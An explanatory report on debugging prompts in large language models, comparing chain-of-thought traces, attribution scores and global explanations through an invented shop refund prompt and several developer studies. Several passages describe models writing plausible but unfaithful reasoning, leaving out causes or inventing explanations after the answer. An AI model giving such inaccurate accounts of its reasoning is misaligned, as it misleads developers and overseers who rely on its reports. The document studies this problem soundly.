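# Chain-of-thought, prompt attribution and global explanations as tools for debugging large language models

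## What an explanation must do to help someone debug a prompt

Debugging a prompt means finding out why a large language model gave a wrong answer and then changing the prompt to correct it. A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt includes instructions, examples and the data to process. Many prompts are now built into software, and Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these embedded prompts in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*. Someone writes the text once, leaving slots that the software fills with new data on every run before sending the prompt to a model. In the paper's opening example, a travel chatbot takes its instructions from a fixed passage and each customer's details from a database.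 "Developer" here means anyone who writes and maintains such a prompt.

A developer with a faulty prompt usually can't step through the model's computation the way a programmer steps through code to find where a value goes wrong. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) points out that many models are reachable only through a text interface that the provider runs. In such cases, the developer sees the input and output text but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

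The output text also varies. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable, but Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warns in its API documentation that results are still not fully deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers round as they calculate. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first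 gives 0.1. Such differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

Some developers cannot turn the randomness down. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, lists temperature as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7. Providers may also update a model without telling anyone. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists both these updates and batching as sources of variation. So a developer who edits a prompt and sees a wrong answer become right can't be sure, from one run, that the edit caused the change.

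### Three kinds of explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. This is a local explanation because it concerns one output. A global explanation describes behaviour over many inputs. Singh and colleagues use "global explanation" for accounts of a model as a whole, most of which require access to the weights. A developer will often want a narrower account of how the model behaves with one prompt across the cases that the prompt has to handle. Inputs and outputs can be enough to produce such an account.

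Three kinds of explanation are candidates for the job.

- Chain-of-thought consists of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer, because somebody prompted or trained it to. The text of one such chain is a trace, and a developer can read it for the step where things went wrong.
- Perturbation-based attribution divides the prompt into segments (tokens, sentences or paragraphs) and removes or replaces them to see how the output changes. Each segment gets a score, and a larger change means a higher score.
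- Global explanations, the third kind, summarise what the model does over many inputs. One might report, for instance, that a support prompt answers billing questions well and gets most questions about cancelled orders wrong.

A chain-of-thought and a set of attribution scores are both local, but the model writes the chain-of-thought itself, whereas attribution scores come from an experiment that somebody runs on the model. A model will also list important words if asked, and such a list can be mistaken for the output of an attribution method. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example with an invented product review that calls an item expensive but of high quality and very useful. The model has to predict whether the reviewer will buy the item, and it lists "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful" as the important words. Like a chain-of-thought,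 this list is text that the model has written about itself, since nobody has removed a word and checked whether the prediction changes.

### The refund prompt

One small case makes it possible to compare the three. The prompt below is invented, and so is the model's behaviour with it. An online shop uses the prompt to decide on returns:

- Sentence A: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery."
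- Sentence B: "Final-sale items are not refundable."
- Sentence C: "Be generous with long-standing customers."

The details of the case follow, with a request to answer REFUND or NO REFUND. A customer since 2015 wants to return a final-sale jacket that arrived 10 days ago. The model answers REFUND. The right answer is NO REFUND, because the shop doesn't take back final-sale goods, even from loyal customers.

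Suppose that the model behaves as follows on this case, and gives the same answer on every run.

| Sentences in the prompt | Answer for the jacket |
|---|---|
| A and C, with or without B | REFUND |
| A without C, with or without B | REFUND |
| C without A, with or without B | REFUND |
| Neither A nor C, with or without B | NO REFUND |

So sentence A is enough to produce the wrong answer, and so is sentence C. Sentence B, the only one that should determine the answer, has no effect as worded. Nobody debugging a real prompt starts with a table like this, and much of the work is finding out what it would contain. Because this case is invented, we know each sentence's effect from the start and can check whether an explanation is right.

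### Why a convincing explanation can point to the wrong sentence

Suppose the model writes a plausible trace before its answer, reasoning that the customer has been with the shop for more than a decade, that the policy asks for generosity towards such customers, and that an exception to the final-sale rule is therefore reasonable. The developer concludes that sentence C caused the answer, deletes it and runs the case again. The answer is still REFUND, because A is enough without C. If the trace had mentioned only the 30-day window, the developer would have made the opposite mistake, tightening A while C still had the same effect.

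The usual terms for describing what is wrong with an explanation come from the distinction between plausible and faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. It can be either without being the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone will act on it.

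The trace about loyalty is partly true, since sentence C really would have been enough to produce REFUND. But it leaves out sentence A, and Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and describes correctly how they relate. Because of this omission, the trace can lead the developer to make an edit that has no effect. A trace that cited, say, the colour of the jacket would have made the developer suspicious.

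Reading an explanation more carefully doesn't help much. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers instead judge whether it fits how they would have decided. That is a poor guide for the refund prompt, because the most human-sounding explanation is the one about a loyal customer.

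Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case with higher stakes. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the written reasoning states that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe that reasoning will look for a detection failure, when the error was in classification. An unfaithful explanation can also keep anyone from looking for a fault at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes spurious correlations among the failures that a persuasive explanation may hide. A model that relies on such a correlation can give the right answer, with plausible reasoning attached, until the data change. How often real traces mislead is an empirical question, covered in "Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer".

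### Three tasks that go by the name of debugging

For the developer in the refund case, debugging could mean finding the cause of one failure, such as why this customer got a refund for this jacket. The full answer is that A and C are each enough to cause the refund and that B has no effect.

It could also mean learning how often the failure recurs. The developer can rerun the same case to see whether the wrong answer was a fluke of sampling, and can run different cases to see how widely the failure occurs. Those might include a new customer with a final-sale jacket, or a final-sale item that arrived 50 days ago. Even the complete table of behaviour above doesn't show whether the model would grant a refund in these cases, because it covers only one customer and one jacket.

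Finally, the developer has to choose an edit that repairs the failure without breaking other cases, and knowing the cause only narrows the options. Deleting both A and C would change the answer for the jacket to NO REFUND, but it would also leave the prompt with no rule that allows a refund. Rewording B to explicitly override A and C is more promising, though a very forceful version might lead the model to refuse refunds on ordinary goods that happened to be discounted.

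Each of the three tasks corresponds to at least one of the questions that Liang and colleagues collected from working developers (discussed in "What developers need to know when a prompt fails").

### Five requirements

These tasks suggest that an explanation for debugging should be faithful, identify something editable, predict the effect of an edit, show whether the failure recurs, and take a reasonable amount of time and money to produce. This report uses these five criteria, which are its own and not a standard from the literature, to compare the three kinds of explanation. Someone with a different purpose, such as a regulator or a customer who wants to know why the shop refused a refund, would choose different criteria.

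Faithfulness comes first because finding a cause depends on it. If an explanation describes something other than what produced the output, the developer can only guess what to change. A faithful explanation doesn't have to cover everything that happens inside the model. Barez and colleagues require only that it get the causally important parts right, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input. For the refund prompt, "A and C each suffice" is faithful enough, even though it leaves out how the model combines them.

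A faithful explanation can still fail to show the developer what to fix. Sentence B had no effect on the answer, so a perfectly faithful account of what produced REFUND could list A and C and omit B, even though B is the sentence to repair. Only the shop's policy, not the model, establishes that B should have prevailed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not refer to the correct answers, because a method should be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. The developer has to compare what happened with what should have happened.

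An explanation must therefore locate something the developer can edit. A developer without access to the weights can change the prompt's wording and examples, the data that the software inserts, and the code around the prompt. "The model gave loyalty too much weight" may be true without identifying anything to change. An accurate explanation of the model's internal components has the same problem if the developer can't alter them. In *Usable XAI*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe making use of explanations as the neglected last mile of the field, and complain that researchers often stop once they have produced and visualized an explanation. In the refund case, the last mile is the step from "A and C produce REFUND" to "reword B".

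An explanation should also let the developer predict what an edit will do before making it. The true account of the refund prompt implies that deleting C alone will change nothing and that deleting A and C together will flip the answer. The loyalty trace suggests that deleting C will flip it, but a single run shows that this is wrong. Much of the prediction's value is that it can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper on machine-written explanations, argues that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it, since otherwise the explanation would fit almost anything. For debugging, the predictions should also cover other cases, because an edit to B that fixes the jacket case is of little use if nobody can tell what it will do to an ordinary return.

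How much the developer should do about the failure depends on how often it happens. If the model grants a wrongful refund once in a thousand runs, it may be cheaper to have an employee check the final-sale cases than to rewrite the prompt and risk new errors. If it grants one for every final-sale item within 30 days, the shop has a serious problem. Even an entirely faithful explanation of a single output cannot by itself distinguish these situations.

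An explanation must not take too many model calls, too much money or too much of the developer's time. According to Wu and colleagues, basic perturbation-based attribution runs the model once for each word of the input. A 600-word prompt therefore needs 600 runs to explain one failure, or 6,000 if the developer repeats each run ten times to average out the variation in outputs. Scoring whole sentences takes fewer runs but does not show which word within a sentence mattered. A trace takes far less computation to obtain, but somebody has to read it, and reading a thousand traces to find a pattern takes a long time. The developer also has to repeat the work after each edit, because the old trace or scores may not apply to the new prompt.

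## What developers need to know when a prompt fails

The five requirements come from reasoning about one invented prompt, and working developers may want something else from an explanation. To find out, Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers in 2024 about changing embedded prompts. They asked each developer what they would ask an imaginary system that had recorded every prompt they had tried and every output. This produced 41 questions. In the spring of 2025, the researchers watched eight graduate students think aloud while editing prompts in their own projects for up to an hour each, which added nine more questions. Fifty developers, including those eight, then rated the questions in a survey, and the researchers checked 72 tools (45 from research papers and 27 commercial ones) for features that would help answer them.

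Sixteen of the 50 questions had no support in any of the tools, and four of those sixteen were among the questions that developers rated most highly:

- Which other parts of the prompt are related to the part I'm changing?
- Which code does this part of the prompt depend on?
- How representative are my test examples?
- Which part of my edit caused the behaviour that followed?

A developer about to reword sentence B in the refund prompt would want to know that sentences A and C apply to the same cases. No tool in the sample would have shown this.

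### What developers ask about a wrong answer

Survey respondents rated how often they needed the answer to each question and how helpful a tool that supplied it would be. The table lists the questions closest to debugging. "Frequent" is the share who chose "always" or "often", and "helpful" is the share who chose "very" or "extremely". The figures come from the paper's main table, which sometimes differs from its running text by a few points.

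| What the developer asks | Frequent | Helpful | Tools with some support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt might have caused this behaviour? | 88% | 85% | 2 |
| Which part of my edit might have caused one version's behaviour? | 67% | 90% | 0 |
| Which part of my edit might explain why two versions behave differently? | 83% | 86% | 0 |
| Which part of the examples or inserted data might have caused it? | 58% | 75% | 0 |
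| Which part of the source code might have caused it? | 83% | 70% | 0 |
| What reason does the model give? | 29% | 73% | 4 |
| What should I change in the prompt? | 86% | 81% | 28 |
| Is there a pattern in when the prompt behaves this way? | 75% | 83% | Some |
| Did my change make anything worse? | 78% | 87% | Some |

These percentages overstate the demand, because respondents rated a specific question only if they had already said that they did the broader task often or that help with it would be useful. The overstatement is largest for the model's own explanations. Among respondents who rated the specific question, 73% wanted a tool to show them the model's reason. But when respondents rated the broader task of debugging through model explanations, only 41% said that help would be very or extremely useful, 30% said slightly or not at all, and only 24% did the task often. For debugging by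 reading the prompt, 68% said that help would be very or extremely useful, and 63% did it often.

Asking the model for an explanation is the easiest way to get one, but it ranked last among the debugging tasks on both ratings. The ratings can't show whether developers distrusted such explanations or had never made a habit of using them. The survey dates from July 2025, and habits may have changed since.

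Twenty-eight tools offer help with deciding what to change in a prompt, but only two with finding the part that caused the problem. Tools that chain several prompts together can narrow a fault down to one prompt, but the developer still has to find the sentence responsible. The 28 repair tools include research programs that automatically search for better wording and commercial products with a one-click "improve" feature.

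Developers need representative test cases even if, as one could argue in defence of this balance, a good enough optimiser removes the need to know the cause. If the jacket is the only test case for the refund prompt, a program that deletes A and C gets a perfect score, so it also needs test cases that cover ordinary returns. Of those who rated the question of whether test examples are representative, 90% called it frequent and 90% called it helpful to answer, but none of the 72 tools addressed it.

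### Looking for the cause by hand

The developers whom Liang and colleagues interviewed and observed did at least part of the work by hand, even where tools existed. They most often looked for a cause by running the prompt, rereading it and trying to connect some passage with the output. One interviewee, who had built a careers chatbot, called finding the places to fix "the big challenge". Rereading the refund prompt would probably lead a developer to sentence C, as the loyalty trace did, and give no hint about A.

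Some developers compared the failing prompt with an earlier version, usually from memory. This is a standard way to debug ordinary software, and delta debugging partly automates it (see "Testing an explanation by editing the prompt"). Suppose someone at the shop added sentence C last week. The jacket gets a refund under both versions, so the comparison shows that adding C didn't cause this refund. But it also suggests that C is harmless, and a developer who therefore tightens A and leaves C alone will still get REFUND.

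The fault may also lie outside the prompt's fixed text. One of the observed students was building an agent to play a video game, and it misbehaved because the code was including hidden levels in the game state it received. Another spent 55 minutes of the session working through the code that assembled a coding agent's prompt. In the shop example, the software might fail to tell the model that the jacket is a final-sale item. REFUND would then be a correct reading of what the model received, and rewording sentence B would not help. None of the 72 tools addressed any of the list's four questions about code.

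A few participants did turn to the model. One added an instruction to a financial classification prompt so that the model would explain each decision, and the student with the video game read the agent's reasoning traces in a logging tool.

Developers also checked by hand whether an edit had worked. One student toggled between the old and new outputs in the code editor. Another put screenshots of the outputs beside tables of metrics. An interviewee described copying a notebook for each version, running it and pasting the results into a spreadsheet, which would be "insane" with 100 versions. Two of the students tried a changed prompt on new inputs to see whether it had the same effect. Comparing one old output with one new one can't separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between runs.

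Failures were easier to study when the prompt had only a few possible answers. The student with the financial classifier drew a heat map of the wrong classifications and moved those cases into a separate file to look for what they had in common. A developer could do the same with the refund prompt, because it has two possible answers and a wrong refund is easy to count. Developers whose prompts produced free text or drove agents were less likely to collect failures this way and relied more on trial and error.

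### Adding a rule and checking by feel

Those accounts mostly concern individuals. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) held hour-long interviews with five practitioners from different industries about how teams discover, diagnose and address failures. The five had two to eleven years' experience and were working on products such as banking chatbots, summaries of call-centre conversations and systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries.

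Their routine was mostly reactive. When colleagues, testers or early users ran into a case that nobody had anticipated, the team added a rule for it to the prompt and quickly checked whether the rule worked on other inputs. Most preferred this to fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the model's weights) because it was faster and cheaper. One practitioner spent two months only adjusting prompts. Accuracy went up, the practitioner said, "but at some point we just had to settle".

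Lee and Kahng asked about diagnosis, but the routine they report goes from a failure to a new rule with no separate step for finding the cause. That can work, since a team at the shop might add "Never refund final-sale jackets" and get the right answer for this customer without learning anything about A or C. But the team still wouldn't know how the prompt handles final-sale boots, and the next person to edit it would have to work with one more rule that might conflict with the others.

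Whether such a fix holds up depends on what the team tests it against. Test sets were often informal, sometimes just a list of examples in a shared document, and their content depended on the product. The teams building database-query assistants sorted questions into easy, medium and hard, so they would notice if an edit made the assistant fail the easy ones. The banking chatbots needed to be tested on irrelevant and nonsensical questions, because real users type anything. Companies selling to other businesses tested for harmful output and for anything a client had forbidden, such as mentioning a competitor's product.

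The practitioners usually judged an edit by looking at a handful of outputs and deciding whether it felt better. On one team, three developers would spend an hour or two running about 100 queries, then lock the prompt if the results looked good. When a client or manager wanted numbers, the team built a test set and labelled every output by hand. One practitioner said that human review was practical only about once a month. Most edits therefore got only the quick check.

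### Eight practitioners with attribution methods to hand

Perhaps developers work this way because they lack better tools. *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, offers some evidence. Beekman built a toolkit with 13 diagnostic methods and 17 metrics, and watched eight machine learning engineers, data scientists and researchers use it between October 2025 and February 2026.

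Three of the methods score each input token by its effect on the output. SHAP approximates each token's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP work backwards through the model's internal calculations, so only people who have the weights can use them. The other methods were mostly standard tests of particular abilities, such as handling negation.

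Each session took about an hour, with 30 minutes of hands-on work. Participants read a brief for a fictional academic search system and had to evaluate a model that either summarised scientific papers or simplified them.

Seven of the eight participants began with a baseline run, leaving the settings mostly unchanged, to see what normal behaviour looked like. Five described checking that the setup worked on a small sample before moving to the full dataset. Nobody drew a conclusion from a single signal. Participants read individual outputs, looked at the metrics, and used a diagnostic method when the two disagreed or something still seemed odd. Six talked about comparing runs to find out whether a change had mattered, and one summed up the usual approach as "me changing something and running it again".

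The attribution methods played a modest part in this. One participant said that SHAP "helped me get the confirmation that the model was not really working well", but that participant already suspected this after looking at the data and the model's outputs. The eventual hypothesis was that the model was poor at understanding semantics. That may well be true, but a developer couldn't use it to identify which sentence in a prompt to edit.

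Six participants didn't know how to interpret a method or metric and had to look something up, consult a language model or ask the facilitator before they could continue. Definitions weren't enough, because someone can know what a score measures without knowing what a low score implies about the model or what to try next. Clarity was the only dimension of a standard user-experience questionnaire on which the toolkit scored below the benchmark average.

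Developers may misread an explanation as well as find it confusing. Beekman's literature review describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists using SHAP and similar tools sometimes trusted the output too much or misunderstood the charts.

All eight participants could describe a sensible process of probing, revising the prompt and comparing results, but none completed a full cycle in the session. Missing features were part of the problem. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the sample that had gone badly, but the toolkit could only do whole runs. It also ran one job at a time, and several participants cancelled long jobs to save time for other things.

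The study's design limits what one can conclude about attribution. Participants had only thirty minutes to use unfamiliar methods, with no training beyond an optional video. The models were small (one had 1.5 billion parameters), and Beekman chose them partly because they ran well on the available hardware. Beekman also designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions, and acknowledges the risk of seeing the intended effects in them.

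The study's most serious limitation for debugging is that the models had no planted fault, so there was no correct diagnosis to compare with the participants' conclusions. There was also no group working without the toolkit. The study can show how people approached the methods and where they got stuck, but not whether attribution made anyone better at finding a cause.

### What developers want and what has helped them

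The survey by Liang and colleagues measures developers' opinions about what they need and what would help. In it, 90% of respondents said it would be very helpful to know which part of an edit caused a behaviour. This is good evidence that developers feel they lack this information, but not that a tool providing it would lead to better prompts. The sample also leans towards the researchers' own contacts and a panel run by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools.

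For *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, an earlier project at TU Delft, Nelen (2024) studied what data scientists needed and then built a tool around those needs. The tool displayed the model's uncertainty, attribution scores for each token, and contrastive explanations, which address why the model produced one output rather than another. In the evaluation, the data scientists found that the tool fitted their workflow and helped them understand the model, but it did not give them the insights they needed to improve accuracy or act on the errors they found. The section "What attribution scores tell someone revising a prompt" covers user studies of other attribution tools.

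The best evidence in these studies that a tool helps developers comes from a system that doesn't explain the model. After their interviews, Lee and Kahng built an editor for developing a prompt and its test set together. The system generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When the developer marks an output as wrong, the system requests a short reason, generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason applies to them too, and proposes a revised prompt. It then runs the new prompt on every test case collected so far.

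In a controlled study with 16 participants, people using this system wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets than people using a baseline system. The model's behaviour also matched their intentions better.

In this system, the developer's written reason is about policy. For the jacket it might be "The final-sale rule applies to loyal customers as well." It describes what the model should have done, and it could be correct even if the developer had no idea that A and C each produced the refund. The three similar inputs might be a final-sale coat, a new customer and an item that arrived yesterday, and they would quickly show whether the failure went beyond one jacket. So the improvement came from better testing and clearer statements of intent. An explanation of the model's behaviour might help further, but this study didn't test one.

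### How the five requirements fare

The best-supported requirement is that an explanation should show developers something they can edit. Developers gave high ratings both to finding the part of the prompt responsible for a failure and to knowing what to change in it. They also want to trace faults to inserted data and to code, which goes further than most explanation methods do. The participants who struggled with Beekman's toolkit similarly lacked a way to get from a score to an action.

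Good evidence also supports showing developers whether a failure recurs. Of those who rated the question, 83% said that help with spotting patterns in a prompt's behaviour would be very or extremely useful, and the teams in Lee and Kahng's interviews kept encountering cases they hadn't imagined. Testing with ordinary examples may not be enough to find such cases. In a simulation that used fixed rules in place of four content moderators, only 3% of the inputs that a model generated as typical led to failures, compared with 64% of those that the researchers' system generated to be difficult.

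Of the resources that debugging takes, developers care most about time. Teams that do a careful human review only once a month won't spend an afternoon explaining each wrong answer, and they have already shown that they will accept a less reliable check if it is quick. They would probably use an attribution method that takes an hour to run and interpret only about as often as they do the monthly review.

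The evidence that developers need to predict the effect of an edit is more indirect. Developers want to know what to change, and then what improved and what got worse. None of the 50 questions is about what an edit will do before anyone has run it. That is reasonable for a single case, because running the new prompt takes seconds. Prediction becomes more valuable when an edit could affect thousands of cases and the developer has to decide which to test.

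Faithfulness has the least support. None of the 50 questions is about whether an explanation is true. The closest is about what reason the model gives, and developers can answer it even if that reason had nothing to do with the output. Beekman's participants checked one signal against another, which offers some protection, but several signals can be consistent with a mistaken suspicion.

Developers may take faithfulness for granted, since someone who asks which part of a prompt caused a failure presumably wants the real cause. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't recognise an unfaithful explanation by reading it, developers misled by one may never find out, and so would have no particular reason to ask for a faithful one.

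## What a developer can learn from chain-of-thought

Few of the developers surveyed by Liang and colleagues often debugged by asking the model for its reasons. But many models now write out reasoning before they answer, even when no one asks, so a developer may already have an explanation.

### How written steps affect the answer

Each token that a language model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. If the model writes "the jacket arrived 10 days ago, which is within 30 days" before it outputs REFUND or NO REFUND, it computes the probabilities of those two answers from text that includes those words.

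In symbols, let *x* be the prompt, *r* the trace and *a* the answer. A model that answers immediately draws *a* from *p*(*a* | *x*), the probabilities of the answers given the prompt. A model that reasons first draws a trace from *p*(*r* | *x*) and then an answer from *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*). The overall chance of an answer is an average over all the traces that the model might have written:

*P*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

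So the same prompt can lead to different answers because the model wrote different traces. The prompt also remains in the input when the model answers, which is why *x* appears in the last term. Sentence C of the refund prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, even if it is never mentioned in the trace.

The software developer Armin Ronacher points out on his blog that reasoning traces "really are just text", which the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. Markers in the output let the surrounding software separate the two.

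### From raising accuracy to explaining answers

Chain-of-thought began as a way to get more right answers. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues improved results by having models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for tasks involving programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to improve results.

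Prompts with examples usually pair each question with a bare answer, but Wei and colleagues included the working between the two. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The working is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. Eight such examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes later work which found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" can trigger the same behaviour.

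To test whether writing out the steps improved the answers, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the steps in one experiment, and write the steps after its answer in another. In both cases, it did about as well as it did with no written reasoning. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the steps, but it doesn't show that the steps include everything the answer depended on.

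Chain-of-thought was presented from the start as a way to explain a model's answers. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that offers a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong, but they added that fully describing the computations behind an answer was still an open question. They acknowledged that the text resembled an ordinary worked solution, but preferred the name "chain of thought" because it mimics a person's step-by-step thinking. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists transparency among the method's benefits because visible steps help us understand how the model reached its conclusion. Singh and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as an explanation built into the answering process, though they warn that its fidelity varies.

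### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Wei and colleagues used prompts to elicit reasoning. Companies now also train models to reason at length without such prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were early examples (Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

The training often uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and reasoning that led to correct answers becomes more likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rewarded traces are often longer. Because the reward depends on the final answer, the training favours text that helps the model reach that answer, even if it is not a good explanation for a human reader.

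An explanation that a developer requests after the answer can't have influenced that answer. If the developer asks why the customer got a refund, the model writes its reply with REFUND already in the input, and it could probably write a reasonable case for NO REFUND if the input contained that instead. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, argue that answering first and explaining afterwards tends to make models invent their explanations. In their method, the model reasons first and then produces the answer and the explanation separately from the same reasoning, so neither can be adjusted to fit the other. A developer who can read what the model wrote before answering should generally prefer that to an explanation requested later.

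### What developers can see of a model's reasoning

Often a developer can't read the trace itself. The table shows what the providers' documentation allows when reasoning is switched on.

| Model | What the developer gets by default | The most the developer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and most other recent Claude models | Nothing | A summary |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the Claude 4.5 models | A summary | A summary |
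| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Nothing | A summary |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download | The full text | The full text |

The entries for Claude come from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. According to the page, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and developers can get only a summary, which a different model writes. Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the reply. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers can likewise get only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and only if they ask for one. Both companies still charge for the full reasoning.

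Developers used to have fuller access to the reasoning of some models. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an earlier documentation page, states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Developers who want the full text now have to use an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for the latter.

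Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A summary may be enough to show that the model considered the customer's loyalty, but debugging can depend on a detail. If the trace calls the jacket a "final-sale item" in one line and a "sale item" in the next, a summary could easily leave out the slip. Researchers also test whether a step matters by removing it from the reasoning and seeing what the model writes without it, which a developer can't do with only a summary.

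### Mistakes that show up in the text

A trace can show a mistake in plain words. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google model, got a GSM8K problem wrong. In 23, the reasoning was right apart from a slip such as a faulty calculation or a missing step. The other 27 had serious errors of understanding or coherence. The two kinds of error need different fixes, since a calculator could correct bad arithmetic but wouldn't help a model that had misunderstood the question.

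The same can happen with the refund prompt. Suppose the trace for the jacket contains the sentence "Final sale means that the price will not drop further." The model has misread the shop's term, and the developer can define it in sentence B. If an item arrived 40 days ago but the trace gives 30, the developer could have the software count the days and insert the result.

A trace might also contain the remark that nothing in the order marks the jacket as a final-sale item. The developer would then check the code instead of sentence B.

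The developer can use such a remark without trusting the trace, by checking whether the order data sent to the model contains the final-sale label. A wrong date is just as easy to check. A claim about why the model decided as it did, such as "I am granting this because the customer is loyal", is much harder to check.

A trace is also cheap, since it comes from a single run and requires no access to the weights.

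The next section, "Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer", covers experiments that use planted hints to test whether traces leave out something that influenced the answer. But even a faithful trace has limits as a debugging tool.

### Asking for reasoning can change the answer

The refund prompt limits the model's output to one of two answers. A developer who adds "explain your reasoning first" to debug it is studying a different prompt, and the answer may change.

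Cahlik and colleagues trained several models on an artificial task: multiply eight numbers by fixed weights, add up the results and report whether the total is positive. When Phi-4 had to answer immediately, it was right 47% of the time, no better than chance. A version trained to write a compact list of intermediate results first was right 94.5% of the time. A developer who used the second version's reasoning to explain the first version's mistakes would be relying on calculations that the first version never wrote down.

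Asking a model to reason step by step can introduce errors as well as remove them. Wei and colleagues found that doing so had a very small or negative effect on the easiest one-step problems, and that smaller models did worse with it because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

If the model starts to answer NO REFUND once the developer adds a request for reasoning to the refund prompt, the developer may have found a fix. Keeping the reasoning in the product could be worth the extra cost and delay. But the new trace describes a run that produced the correct answer, and it doesn't explain why the model failed with the old prompt.

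This problem largely disappears when the product already uses a model that reasons before every answer. According to Anthropic, developers can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5. Requesting a summary of the reasoning doesn't change the model's input, because a different model writes the summary and the first model never receives it. The developer is then at least reading an account of the same process that produces customers' answers.

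### Looking for the step where it went wrong

The trace for a refund decision might be a paragraph long. OpenAI reports that its models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for harder tasks. In the study by Du and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, with its "thinking" mode on, produced hundreds and sometimes more than a thousand steps per mathematics problem.

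A developer who reads a chain of thought from the top and stops at the first false statement may not have found the cause of a wrong answer, because models often go back and correct themselves. A statement can also be false only because it relies on an earlier one, and the developer then has to work backwards to find out which.

A wrong answer may not come from a single step in the reasoning. Du and colleagues repeatedly stopped the model partway through its reasoning and let it continue from there, to measure how likely it was to reach the same final answer. In traces that ended in a wrong answer with thinking on, this likelihood rose gradually in 59% of cases and jumped at a single step in 24%. In another 12%, the model was already more likely than not to give that wrong answer from the first step.

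With thinking off, between 48% and 56% of the wrong answers came from a sudden jump, depending on the size of the model. The step that stated the final answer was responsible for a large change more often than any other type of step. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. In those cases, a developer could read every line before the final answer without finding a mistake.

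The study tested small models doing mathematics, and larger models may go wrong in other ways. It didn't test whether a person or a model can pick out the first false statement, but it does suggest that finding that statement wouldn't always reveal the cause.

### How well readers judge which steps matter

A developer reading a trace also has to decide which of its steps mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people do this, using traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote for simple mathematics problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the rewritten sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the removed sentence as having influenced the later one.

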